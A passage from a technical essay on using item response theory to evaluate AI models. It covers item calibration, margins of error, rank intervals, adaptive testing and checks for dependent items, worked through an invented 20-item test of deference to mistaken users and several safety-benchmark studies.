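2. For each person, work out how probable their answers would be at each of the ten points, multiply by the point's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Someone who got only items 1, 3 and 5 right has a 32 per cent chance of being at −0.44, 49 per cent at 0.44 and 14 per cent at 1.33.
3. Add these fractions up over everyone. About 402 of the 1,000 people are expected at 0.44, and of those, 374 got item 1 right and 206 got item 3 right.
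4. For each item, fit a logistic curve to the resulting proportions, which at 0.44 are 93 per cent for item 1 and 51 per cent for item 3.
5. Return to step 2 with the new curves, and repeat until they stop changing.

Item 3 had a = 0.97 and b = 0.39 after one round. After 44 rounds, the estimates had settled at a = 0.89 and b = −0.28, which match a standard program's values to two decimals.

Testers score the respondents in a separate step, with the item parameters held fixed. Many keep the standard normal prior for this step too and report the most plausible θ given the prior and the answers. The prior pulls scores towards the panel's average. In the invented test, it lowers the estimate for a total of 16 from 0.92 to 0.82. It also gives an estimate of 1.82 for a total of 20, which would otherwise have no finite estimate.

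### Bayesian sampling

Bayesian sampling estimates the item and respondent parameters together, starting from a prior for each one. One Stan example gives each θ a standard normal prior, ln a a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and b a very wide prior.

A simple sampler then starts from arbitrary values and draws a new θ for each respondent at random, favouring values that fit that respondent's answers and the current item parameters. Next, it draws a new a and b for each item in the same way, using the new θ values, and then repeats both steps. After many rounds, the draws come from the posterior distribution, in which each combination of values appears in proportion to its plausibility given the answers and the priors. The tester discards the early rounds and keeps a few thousand later ones. A model's score is its average θ over these draws, and the spread of its θ values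 shows the uncertainty in that score.

Each posterior draw includes a full set of item parameters, so the spread of a model's position across draws also reflects uncertainty about the items. Scoring with fixed item parameters leaves out this uncertainty. Sampling is therefore better for a small trait test, with perhaps 56 models and 20 items, where the item parameters are very uncertain. Marginal maximum likelihood is usually faster and works well when the panel is large and the models' positions are roughly normally distributed.

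Both methods can fail on very large tables. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* tested mirt, a widely used program for marginal maximum likelihood, on six benchmarks with 2,211 models. Mirt failed to converge on the four benchmarks with more than 1,000 items. The framework's method, which alternates between updating the estimates for models and for items, ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

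With a small panel, Bayesian results also depend heavily on the priors. The Stan guide reports that widening the priors noticeably changed the results even for the simpler Rasch model, with 400 simulated students and 100 questions. A tester with a few dozen models should therefore refit with wider and narrower priors and report how much the scores change.

### Too few respondents per item

In Briggs's example, each item's two parameters are estimated from 1,000 answers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the four-parameter curve to 12 models and 41,871 items, so each item's four parameters are estimated from at most 12 answers. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 different patterns, so most of the items must share a pattern with other items. There is no basis in the answers for assigning different parameters to items with the same pattern.

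Zhou and colleagues estimated the parameters with a pair of neural networks and report that the results were stable. When they refitted on random subsets of the items, the parameters correlated with those from the full set at 0.74 to 0.95. But the same 12 models answered every subset, so this check can't show whether a different set of models would give similar parameters.

In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and the error in θ with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in the item parameters therefore takes four times as many models. Asking the same models again doesn't have this effect, because it reduces the noise in their answers but doesn't add respondents.

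Poorly estimated item parameters do less harm to the models' scores when the test is long. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. On the 473 tasks that some runs solved and others didn't, the 2PL fitted better than the Rasch model, but the θ values from the two correlated at 0.995. Errors in individual discriminations mostly cancel over hundreds of items, but less so over 20. They matter most when the tester uses the discriminations to choose which items to keep.

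### An item that splits the panel perfectly

Suppose six models have known positions of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the lower three answer 0 to an item while the upper three answer 1. With b = 0, a steeper curve (larger a) always makes these answers more probable, so the best-fitting a is infinite. A prior on a makes the estimate finite. The table uses the prior for ln a from the Stan example, scaled to a maximum of 1.

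| a | Probability of the six answers | Prior weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The product peaks at about a = 3.5. The answers show only that a is probably not small, and the upper limit comes entirely from the prior, so a wider prior would give a higher estimate.

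Perfect splits are common by chance in small panels. In a panel of eight strong models at θ = 1 and four weak ones at θ = −1, each model gives the expected answer to an ordinary item (a = 1.5, b = 0) with probability 0.82, and all 12 do so about 9 per cent of the time. In a bank of 1,000 such items, about 90 would seem to have infinite discrimination, and a tester looking for the best items would choose them. With 56 models divided between the same two positions, only about one item in 80,000 would split them perfectly.

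Items that every model passes or fails cause a similar problem for b. Its estimate goes towards minus infinity if every model passes the item, and towards plus infinity if every model fails it. Testers usually remove such items because the items can't separate the models in the panel, although they might separate the models in a different panel.

### Calibrating eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested many more models than most AI studies do, but they still had far more items than models. They gave 192 chat models 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and collected one answer per item from each model at temperature zero. The models, both open-weight and proprietary, ranged from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. An answer scored 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. After they removed items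 without usable answers and items on which all models scored the same, 5,067 remained.

They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark by marginal maximum likelihood. Without priors on the item parameters, most of these fits did not converge within the iteration limit, so they added a log-normal prior on *a* and a normal prior on the intercept, which equals −*ab*. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also uses priors to stabilise its fit when items outnumber models.

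To see whether the priors helped, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the panel at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. They did this ten times on two sets of harmful requests:

| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
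| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The best items therefore looked good mostly because of which models happened to be in the half. The improvement with priors shows that the estimates became more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, because a prior narrow enough to give every item the same value of a would score 100 per cent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the item parameters unchanged, so narrow priors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

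They also compared the 2PL with simpler and richer curves. An extra parameter can always improve the fit to the answers in hand, so a fair comparison needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n,

where L is the probability of the answers under the best-fitting parameters, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of respondents. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. Another common criterion, AIC, charges 2 per parameter instead of ln n, which is about 5.1 for 170 models.

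No curve with more parameters than the 2PL improved BIC. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passed some bad responses. Adding a ceiling as well sometimes gave a lower likelihood than the floor alone. The four-parameter curve includes the three-parameter one as a special case, so its maximum likelihood cannot be lower, and the software must have failed to find the best fit in those cases.

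The comparison with equal discriminations is less clear-cut. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, and AIC also favoured separate ones, but BIC favoured equal discriminations on seven. On HarmBench, for example, the reported differences imply that separate discriminations for the 296 items lower −2 ln L by about 1,200. This exceeds the added AIC penalty of about 590 but not the added BIC penalty of about 1,500.

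Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discount the BIC result because the fitted discriminations vary tenfold. But a small panel would produce some spread even if the true values were equal, and likelihood-ratio tests are designed for data with many more respondents than parameters. Their better evidence comes from models they left out of the fit. They could predict these models' full scores more accurately from a few well-chosen items than from random ones. This suggests the item parameters contain real information, and a 2PL with priors is a reasonable compromise.

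### Who is in the panel

The formulas treat respondents as independent draws from a population, but many AI models are closely related. Of the 192 models, 100 came from five developers, including 36 from Alibaba. Some are versions of the same model, and some from different companies share a base, as DeepSeek, Nvidia and Nous Research all built models on Meta's Llama. If 192 models came in groups of four, and answers to an item correlated at 0.5 within each group, they would give only about as much information as 77 independent models for estimating the share of models that pass that item.

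Takayama and Shimizu found patterns linked to model family in results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. On questions about government and politics, models with similar estimated abilities had different average scores, and one distinct band consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral's. They calculated standard errors by assuming that respondents are independent, and they acknowledge that related models can violate this assumption.

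One remedy is to include the relationships between respondents in the equation for θ. Bulut's coding agents each combined a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut wrote each agent's θ as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and a term for the pair. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in θ, the scaffold for 14 per cent and the pair for 5 per cent. On a trait test, the same approach could separate what a family of models shares from what is particular to each member. It needs several models from each family, because with only one, the family's effect can't be distinguished from the model's own.

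The abilities of the models in a panel also need not follow a bell curve. Zhou and colleagues added four weak models to eight strong ones, because strong models alone would have passed most items and made those items look uninformative. The added models help reveal differences between items, but they split the panel into two clusters of ability. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much the shape of the distribution matters. They used realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks to simulate answers under 18,000 conditions, and compared four estimation methods, including marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling and a neural network. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, while the methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings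 when the panel was small or its abilities were far from normally distributed.

They recommend that testers run a similar check on their own data by simulating answers from the fitted parameters, refitting the model, and checking whether the new estimates are close to those parameters. Bulut did this for the Rasch-type model with 27 or 54 simulated runs, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is encouraging for b, but it doesn't test how well a can be estimated, because this model doesn't estimate a. The result also doesn't extend to panels with clusters, because Bulut drew the abilities from normal distributions.

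Even accurate item parameters depend on the panel of models used to estimate them. Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1.5 in a varied panel, and a tester recalibrates it on models that resemble one another, whose positions have half the spread. If the tester again sets the standard deviation of the positions to 1, the item's a falls to 0.75 and two models that were one unit apart are now two units apart, though neither the item nor the models have changed. The tester can undo this rescaling if some items or models appear in both panels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to avoid the dependence on a panel by not basing its scales on a population.

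### Using answer probabilities

A language model produces more information than a single yes or no. If it must answer immediately, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and some providers make these probabilities available. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer that scores 1. Takayama and Shimizu use the 0.7 itself as a fractional response q, which adds

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

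to the quantity they maximise, where P is the chance of a 1 under the 2PL. For an ordinary answer, q is 1 or 0 and the expression is the usual log-probability, so the same fit can include models that give only yes or no.

In the invented test, a model with a 0.5 probability of siding with the user on each of the 20 items has a fractional total of exactly 10. If we sampled one answer per item instead, its total would vary by chance.

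Collecting probabilities instead of yes/no answers partly makes up for a small panel. In one simulation, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that gave binary answers. Adding 50 models that gave probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 that gave binary answers. But adding a few models with binary answers to 100 that gave probabilities made the item estimates worse when every response had equal weight. The size of these effects in practice depends on how noisy real probabilities are, and Takayama and Shimizu assumed a noise level instead of measuring it.

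Truong and Koyejo cite a related method that reportedly calibrates items reliably with as few as two test takers. With only two, though, an item's parameters mostly describe how those two models differ on it. If the models' positions are fixed at 0 and 1, a curve can fit both probabilities exactly whenever the second is higher, so the data can't show whether the curve has the wrong shape. Such a calibration may be good enough for tracking one model through training, but it provides little information about how an item works across model families.

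Mixing binary answers with probabilities also requires that the two formats have the same average. This fails at temperature zero, where a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 answers yes every time. Takayama and Shimizu compared the two formats on MMLU for 22 models. The binary answers, collected at temperature zero, tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared when the researchers converted each set of probabilities into the most likely answer. A tester who needs both formats should therefore sample the binary answers at temperature 1, with the same prompt. The method is harder to apply to models that reason before answering, because the probability of their final answer depends on that reasoning.

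The probability that a model answers "yes" measures its response to one form of an item more exactly than a single yes/no answer does. It also includes any bias towards a particular word or answer position, so balanced keying and several forms of each item are still necessary.

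## Computing the margin of error

Calibration gives each item a known curve, and we use these curves to estimate both a model's position and the likely error in that estimate. On the invented test of 20 deference items, the 95 per cent margin of error for a model in the middle of the scale is about ±0.58. This margin covers only chance variation in the answers, and other errors can be larger.

### Information and the standard error

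Suppose we raise a candidate value of θ slightly. The log-probability of a 1 rises at the rate a(1 − P), where P is the chance of a 1, and the log-probability of a 0 falls at the rate aP. At the true position, these slopes average zero, and their variance is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

This is the item's Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the answers are independent, the information from different items adds up. The best-fitting θ is the value at which the slopes of all the answers sum to zero. At the true position, the sum typically misses zero by √I, where I is now the total information, and it falls by about I for each unit that θ rises. The estimate therefore typically misses the true position by √I/I, so

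standard error = 1/√I.

For a model at θ = 0, each item of the invented test has P = 0.5 and an information of 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625. The 20 items together give 11.25, so the standard error is 1/√11.25 = 0.30. The 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.58. The formula is approximate but works well here, because the interval contains the true position whenever the model's total is between 6 and 14, which happens 96 per cent of the time.

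Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Discrimination has a larger effect than the number of items, because information is proportional to its square. An item with a = 0.75 gives a quarter as much information as one with a = 1.5, so it would take 80 of the former to match 20 of the latter.

Items far from a model's position add little information about that position, because the model's answers to them are almost certain in advance. The table shows the margin of error from the same 20 items for models at other positions.

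| Position θ | Information per item | Total information | Standard error | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 11.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 6.71 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.03 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.43 | 0.82 |

The last column adds a standard normal prior, explained below. At θ = 3, the test can show that a model is near the top of the scale, but not exactly where.

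The margin of error affects claims that item response models can separate AI models bunched at the top of a benchmark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models answered more than 95 per cent of the 1,000 items safely, and their fitted positions ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues treat this spread as extra resolution, and some of it is, but a model with a safety score of 0.999 has given only one unsafe answer. If all the items had a = 1, its standard error would be about 1.0, compared with 0.16 for a model that scored 0.957.

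### Telling two models apart

The error in a difference combines the errors of both scores. Near the middle of the invented scale, each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.30, so the standard error of the difference between two models is √2 × 0.30, or 0.42. Their estimates must therefore differ by about 0.83 to be significantly different at the 95 per cent level, which is a gap of six or seven answers out of 20. Totals of 7 and 13 are not quite far enough apart, because the standard error grows slightly away from the centre, but totals of 7 and 14 are.

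Some people wait until the two 95 per cent intervals no longer overlap, which is too strict because it requires a gap of 1.17. A test with a threshold of 0.83 will miss a true difference of exactly that size about half the time. With these 20 items, the test has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.2 or more.

### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

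The interval of ±0.58 is a 95 per cent confidence interval. If we repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true position. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the true position lies inside this particular interval.

A Bayesian credible interval does, but it needs a prior, which specifies how plausible each position was before the model answered any items. A standard normal prior adds 1 to the information, about as much as two of the invented items. At θ = 0, this brings the total to 12.25. The posterior standard deviation, the Bayesian counterpart of the standard error, is then 1/√12.25 = 0.29.

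The prior pulls the estimate towards the panel's average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. The estimate keeps roughly I/(I + 1) of its distance from zero. If the items are at the model's position, it keeps 74 per cent on a five-item test, 92 per cent on 20 items and 99 per cent on 200. On the invented test, a model with a total of 16 has a confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.65 and a credible interval from about 0.16 to 1.47.

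Shrinkage reduces the average error across a panel of models that resembles the prior, but it makes the estimates for unusual models worse. The 95 per cent credible intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time on average across such a panel, but less often for a model that really is extreme. Safety testers are often looking for extreme models, so it helps to report the unshrunken estimate too. Shrinkage also makes scores from tests of different lengths hard to compare, because it pulls scores from shorter tests further towards the average.

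### What the usual interval leaves out

The standard error of 0.30 describes chance variation in the answers. For a model at temperature zero, this means variation in which of many similar items it scores 1 on. The formula also assumes independence, so adding a paraphrase of every item would cut the computed error to 0.21 without adding real evidence.

The formula also treats a and b as known. Bayesian sampling carries their uncertainty into the score, and with other methods a tester can add it in four steps:

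1. Draw a plausible set of item parameters, for example by resampling the panel's models with replacement, refitting the items and putting the result on the original scale.
2. Score the model with that set, and record the estimate and its squared standard error.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Add the average squared standard error to the variance of the estimates across sets, and take the square root.

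If each b in the invented test had an independent error of 0.3, these errors would mostly cancel over the 20 items, and the standard error would rise only from 0.30 to 0.31. If all 20 shared an error of typical size 0.2, the standard error would rise to 0.36, and adding more items with the same error would not reduce the shared part. A shared error shifts the scores of all models that answer the same items by about the same amount, so it matters when a tester compares a score with a fixed threshold but largely cancels when the tester compares two of those models.

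The choice of items is a separate source of error. Suppose a model always passes 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions and always fails the other 50. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 50 per cent, with no error. As an estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions, that figure has a standard error of five percentage points. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on all similar questions generalized accuracy. The agency tested 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A trait test needs a margin of error that includes the choice of items, because the aim is to learn how a model treats mistaken users in general, and the 20 facts in the test are only examples.

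How much wider the interval becomes depends on what the tester counts as one unit of evidence. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. They analysed the same answers in several ways, which changed the standard error of the average difference between any two models but not the difference itself.

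When they counted every answer as a separate unit, each model had a clear rank. When they averaged within subjects and counted the 57 subjects as units, several intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Counting the prompts as units made the ranks clear again, even with only 57 prompts. For MMLU, the choice of subjects matters more than the choice of prompts. A deference test could have the same problem if it covered only a few topics, because a model might defer on medical claims but not on historical ones.

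The result for prompts may not carry over to yes/no trait items, where wording has a larger effect. If a test uses only one form, adding items doesn't remove that form's effect on the score.

### Reporting uncertain ranks

A ranking by score doesn't show this uncertainty. Neuhof and Benjamini instead report a range of ranks for each model. If 1 is the highest rank, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the number of models in the panel minus the number that score significantly lower.

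The table applies this to five invented models, each with a standard error of 0.30.

| Model | Estimated θ | Ranks, each pair tested alone | Ranks, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 0.5 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 0.2 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| D | −0.1 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| E | −0.9 | 4–5 | 3–5 |

Five models make ten pairs, and ten tests at the 95 per cent level are fairly likely to produce at least one false difference. The last column therefore uses Holm's correction, as do Neuhof and Benjamini. It tests the largest gap first, requiring 2.8 standard errors here, then requires slightly less for each smaller gap and stops at the first gap that fails. After the correction, model C could rank anywhere from first to last.

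With very many items, even tiny differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and testing whether the difference exceeds it. Their ranges describe one benchmark, and *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) adds a second kind of interval for a model's likely rank on future tasks.

In a Bayesian analysis, the probability that one model is above another is the share of posterior draws in which its θ is higher. For two models with estimates of 0.5 and 0 and posterior standard deviations of 0.29, this probability is about 89 per cent. Mandujano Reyes (2026) computed such probabilities in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* for the 12 models that Zhou and colleagues had studied, using 29,309 items. The probability that one model was above the other exceeded 95 per cent for only 2 of the 66 pairs.

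That result is hard to believe with so many items. In Mandujano Reyes's data, ranking by plain accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen items put about 94 per cent of the pairs in the same order as ranking on the full set. Such agreement would be very unlikely if most of the order were due to chance. The intervals are probably too wide because the method approximates the posterior around an already trained neural network.

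Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report nearly the opposite for their eight safety benchmarks. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5 per cent of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of them. This is a much looser standard, because each pair has eight chances to differ. Both figures depend heavily on the method and the panel, so a tester should report the standard errors along with any count of distinguishable pairs.

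### Choosing items as the test goes on

An item gives the most information about models near its cut-point, so a tester can make fewer calls by choosing each item based on the answers so far. Educational testers call this computerised adaptive testing. For a model at θ = 2, one item with a = 1.5 and b = 2 gives as much information as five or six items with a = 1.5 and b = 0. Adaptive testing can help with a large bank of varied items, but not with the invented test, where all the items are identical.

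Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system called ATLAS that works as follows:

1. Start with an estimate of 0 and give the item whose cut-point is closest to it.
2. Update the estimate, taking the average of θ over the posterior.
3. Compute the information of every remaining item at the new estimate, and pick the next item at random from the best five, so that the test doesn't always use the same few.
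4. Stop when the standard error reaches a target, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

ATLAS's items were calibrated on thousands of models from a public leaderboard, and the system was tested on others. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves choosing the most likely continuation of a short text, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the benefit was mainly that ATLAS needed fewer items. Its average error was 0.155 with 70 items, compared with 0.167 for 100 random ones.

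The error on HellaSwag is larger than the target standard error implies. ATLAS aimed for a standard error of 0.1, which would give an average absolute error of about 0.08 if errors were normally distributed. A standard error of 0.1 requires a total information of 100, or about 2.4 from each of the 41 items. Those items would need discriminations above 3, twice those of the invented items. If the selected items discriminate less sharply than the calibration suggests, or if the answers to them share an influence besides the trait, the test stops too early.

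*Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) explains that overestimated discriminations do particular harm in adaptive testing because the program favours items that seem more informative. An item with a true a of 1.5 and an estimated a of 2 seems to give an information of 1.0 at its cut-point instead of 0.56. Twenty such items would produce a reported standard error of 0.22 when the correct value is 0.30. In the paper's simulations, a fully Bayesian method worked best of three ways to allow for calibration error. ATLAS had 3,467 models for calibrating HellaSwag, so random calibration error is probably not the main cause of its excess error, but it could be the main cause in a trait test with a few dozen models.

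Calibration can also become less accurate as new models are released. On ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues calibrated the items on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. The average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

### How much shorter a test can be

In the safety results, adaptive item selection reduced prediction error much more on very short tests than on longer ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their items on three quarters of the models and predicted the full benchmark scores of the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items gave an error 18 to 34 per cent lower than ten random items. With 25 items, the error was 4 to 21 per cent lower. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

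Spagliardi and colleagues judged short tests by how well they reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptive items gave a rank correlation of 0.91 and six random items gave about 0.73, but random selection did as well as adaptive selection at around 50 items. On HarmBench, random selection did as well even in the shortest tests. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. The SafetyBench calibration used only 19 models for 11,435 items, which may have produced poor item parameters. But adaptive selection still gave a small gain on a biology benchmark with equally few models, so the small number of models can't be the whole explanation.

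Spagliardi and colleagues attribute the pattern on AIR-Bench to a shortage of highly discriminating items. The adaptive program uses these up first, and a larger random sample includes some of them by chance. Random sampling also has an advantage when the goal is to estimate the average over all items, because it doesn't rely on a response curve. The sampling error keeps shrinking as the sample grows, while errors in the curve or the item parameters can remain.

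A high rank correlation can also hide errors in ordering models with similar scores, because most of the correlation comes from pairs that are far apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a short test to order them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. With ten items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no selection method reached 80 per cent for models 3.5 points apart. Reaching it for models with similar accuracy often took 250 items, and at that length random selection was competitive with the other methods.

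This supports using adaptive selection for quick trait checks of 10 to 25 items, if the item bank has already been calibrated with a large panel. For tests of 50 or more items, a random sample balanced by topic and keying is simpler and about as good. Adaptive selection also needs a rule to keep the numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equal.

### Reproducing a score and measuring a trait

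All of these studies judge the short test mainly by its agreement with the long one, so any fault in the long test carries over. In the imaginary panel from earlier, the models differ only in their yes habit, and the correlation between items is 0.6. On a benchmark of 200 forward-keyed items, a random ten would correlate with the full score at 0.97, although both tests would measure only the habit. Adaptive selection would do no better, because it favors the items with the highest discrimination, and those would be the ones that measure the habit best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly note that their own short tests reproduce the benchmarks but don't show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment.

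Choosing whether to reproduce accuracy or estimated ability (θ) also involves an assumption. Li and colleagues show two models that both got 83.3 per cent of WinoGrande right but had θ estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 because they answered different items correctly. They present this as an advantage of θ over accuracy. *Position* (2025) objects that the two scores rest on different theories of what a capability is, and that using one without stating its theory invites misreading. The θ estimates describe the two models better than a tie does if the items with high discrimination are also the best measures of the trait, but the tie is closer to the truth if those items discriminate for some other reason.

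Agreement with a different test is better evidence than agreement with a longer version of the same test. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with rankings on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. The rank correlation was 0.74 using θ and 0.50 using accuracy, which suggests that θ measured something the two tests share. For a yes/no trait test, the second test would also need to be one where a habit of saying yes can't raise the score.

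## Testing whether items are independent and one trait is enough

The standard error of 0.30 for the invented test is right only if its 20 answers are separate pieces of evidence about one trait. If the items are near-copies, the true error can be twice as large, and the usual output won't show it. If the items measure two traits, the score mixes them, and what it measures depends on how many items of each kind the test contains.

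### Why the evidence adds up

Under local independence, the probability of a whole row of answers is a product with one factor per item:

L(θ) = ∏ P^x (1 − P)^(1 − x).

Here x is the answer, so an item contributes P if x is 1 and 1 − P if x is 0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the information from different items adds up.

Suppose the 20 items are five questions, each paraphrased four times, and the model always answers all four paraphrases of a question alike. The 20 answers then carry only as much information as five. For a model at θ = 0, the total information is 5 × 0.5625 = 2.81 instead of 11.25, and the standard error is 1/√2.81 = 0.60. The software still adds up the information from 20 items and reports a standard error of 0.30. Its 95 per cent interval contains the true position only when the total score is 8 or 12, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time.

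Real paraphrases agree less perfectly. If each cluster has m items whose answers correlate at r among respondents with the same θ, the error variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

| Correlation r between paraphrases | Growth in error variance | Equivalent number of independent items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.47 |
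| 1 | 4.0 | 5 | 0.60 |

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) warn in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* that dependence also makes a test look more reliable than it is. If answers to different questions correlate at 0.2 across a panel, five questions have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56. Adding three perfect paraphrases of each raises alpha to 0.91 without adding any evidence. Calibration can make the problem worse, because agreement among paraphrases raises the estimated discriminations, which further shrinks the reported standard error.

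### What items can share

Items that paraphrase each other are the most obvious case of dependence, but items can also be dependent because they share a template, a passage or a topic. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. A model trained to be careful about medicine may defer less on all the medical items than its θ predicts.

Items can also share a judge when a second model scores free-text replies. The judge's random errors do little harm if it scores each reply in a separate call. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) tested whether such calls are independent by having eight language-model classifiers each label 20 prompts 100 times. It reports that the eight sets of answers departed from independence on only one prompt, about as many as chance would produce.

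A judge's consistent preferences are more dangerous. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) apply a two-parameter response model to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply. They treat each reply as a respondent and each criterion as an item, and GPT-5.5 decides whether the reply meets the criterion. They added artificial errors to these verdicts, then compared the item response estimate with a plain count of criteria met to see which stayed closer to the error-free count. The item response estimate did better in all 19 comparisons when the errors fell on 30 per cent of the criteria, but worse in all 19 when the artificial judge was lenient towards longer replies.

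The second result shows that no test of independence can detect an influence that raises one respondent's score on all the items, because such an influence looks exactly like the trait. It could come from the judge or from a form that all the items share.

### Yen's Q3

The most widely used check for dependence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen published in 1984. The tester fits the response model and computes a residual for every answer by subtracting the predicted chance of a 1 from the answer. On an item of the invented test, a model at θ = 1 has a 0.82 chance of deferring, so its residual is 0.18 if it defers and −0.82 if it doesn't. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across the panel. A high positive value means models that defer unexpectedly on one item tend to do so on the other.

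Independent items have a Q3 slightly below zero because the tester estimates θ from the same answers. This makes a respondent's residuals roughly cancel out, so a positive residual on one item must be offset by negative residuals on others. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes Yen's rule that the expected value is about −1/(n − 1) for n items. For 20 items, that is about −0.05. Many testers therefore subtract the average Q3 from each value to get an adjusted Q3. In a worked example in *Getting ready*, the largest Q3 is 0.39 and the average is −0.08, so the adjusted value is 0.47.

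The average Q3 is almost no help in detecting dependent items, so the tester has to look at the individual pairs. If a 20-item test consists of four perfect paraphrases of each of five questions, the 30 pairs from the same question have a Q3 of 1 and the other 160 pairs have a Q3 of about −0.25. The average is −0.05, the same as for 20 independent items.

How high a Q3 has to be before it matters is less settled. Christensen and colleagues describe the usual cut-offs as arbitrary rules of thumb, and they vary in practice. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) flagged two pairs of test questions, with adjusted values of 0.24 and −0.23, and dismissed the second after considering its content and negative sign. The radiography survey had values from −0.37 to 0.26 and concluded that its items were independent. The documentation for Winsteps, a Rasch analysis program, describes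 items as highly dependent when their residual correlation is above 0.7 (*Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*).

No fixed cut-off can suit every panel, because chance alone produces larger correlations when there are fewer respondents. With 56 models, Q3 values for independent items typically stray from their average by about 0.13, so around 26 of the 190 pairs in a 20-item test would fall outside ±0.20 by luck. A tester can find the right threshold by simulation:

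1. Fit the response model to the real table of answers.
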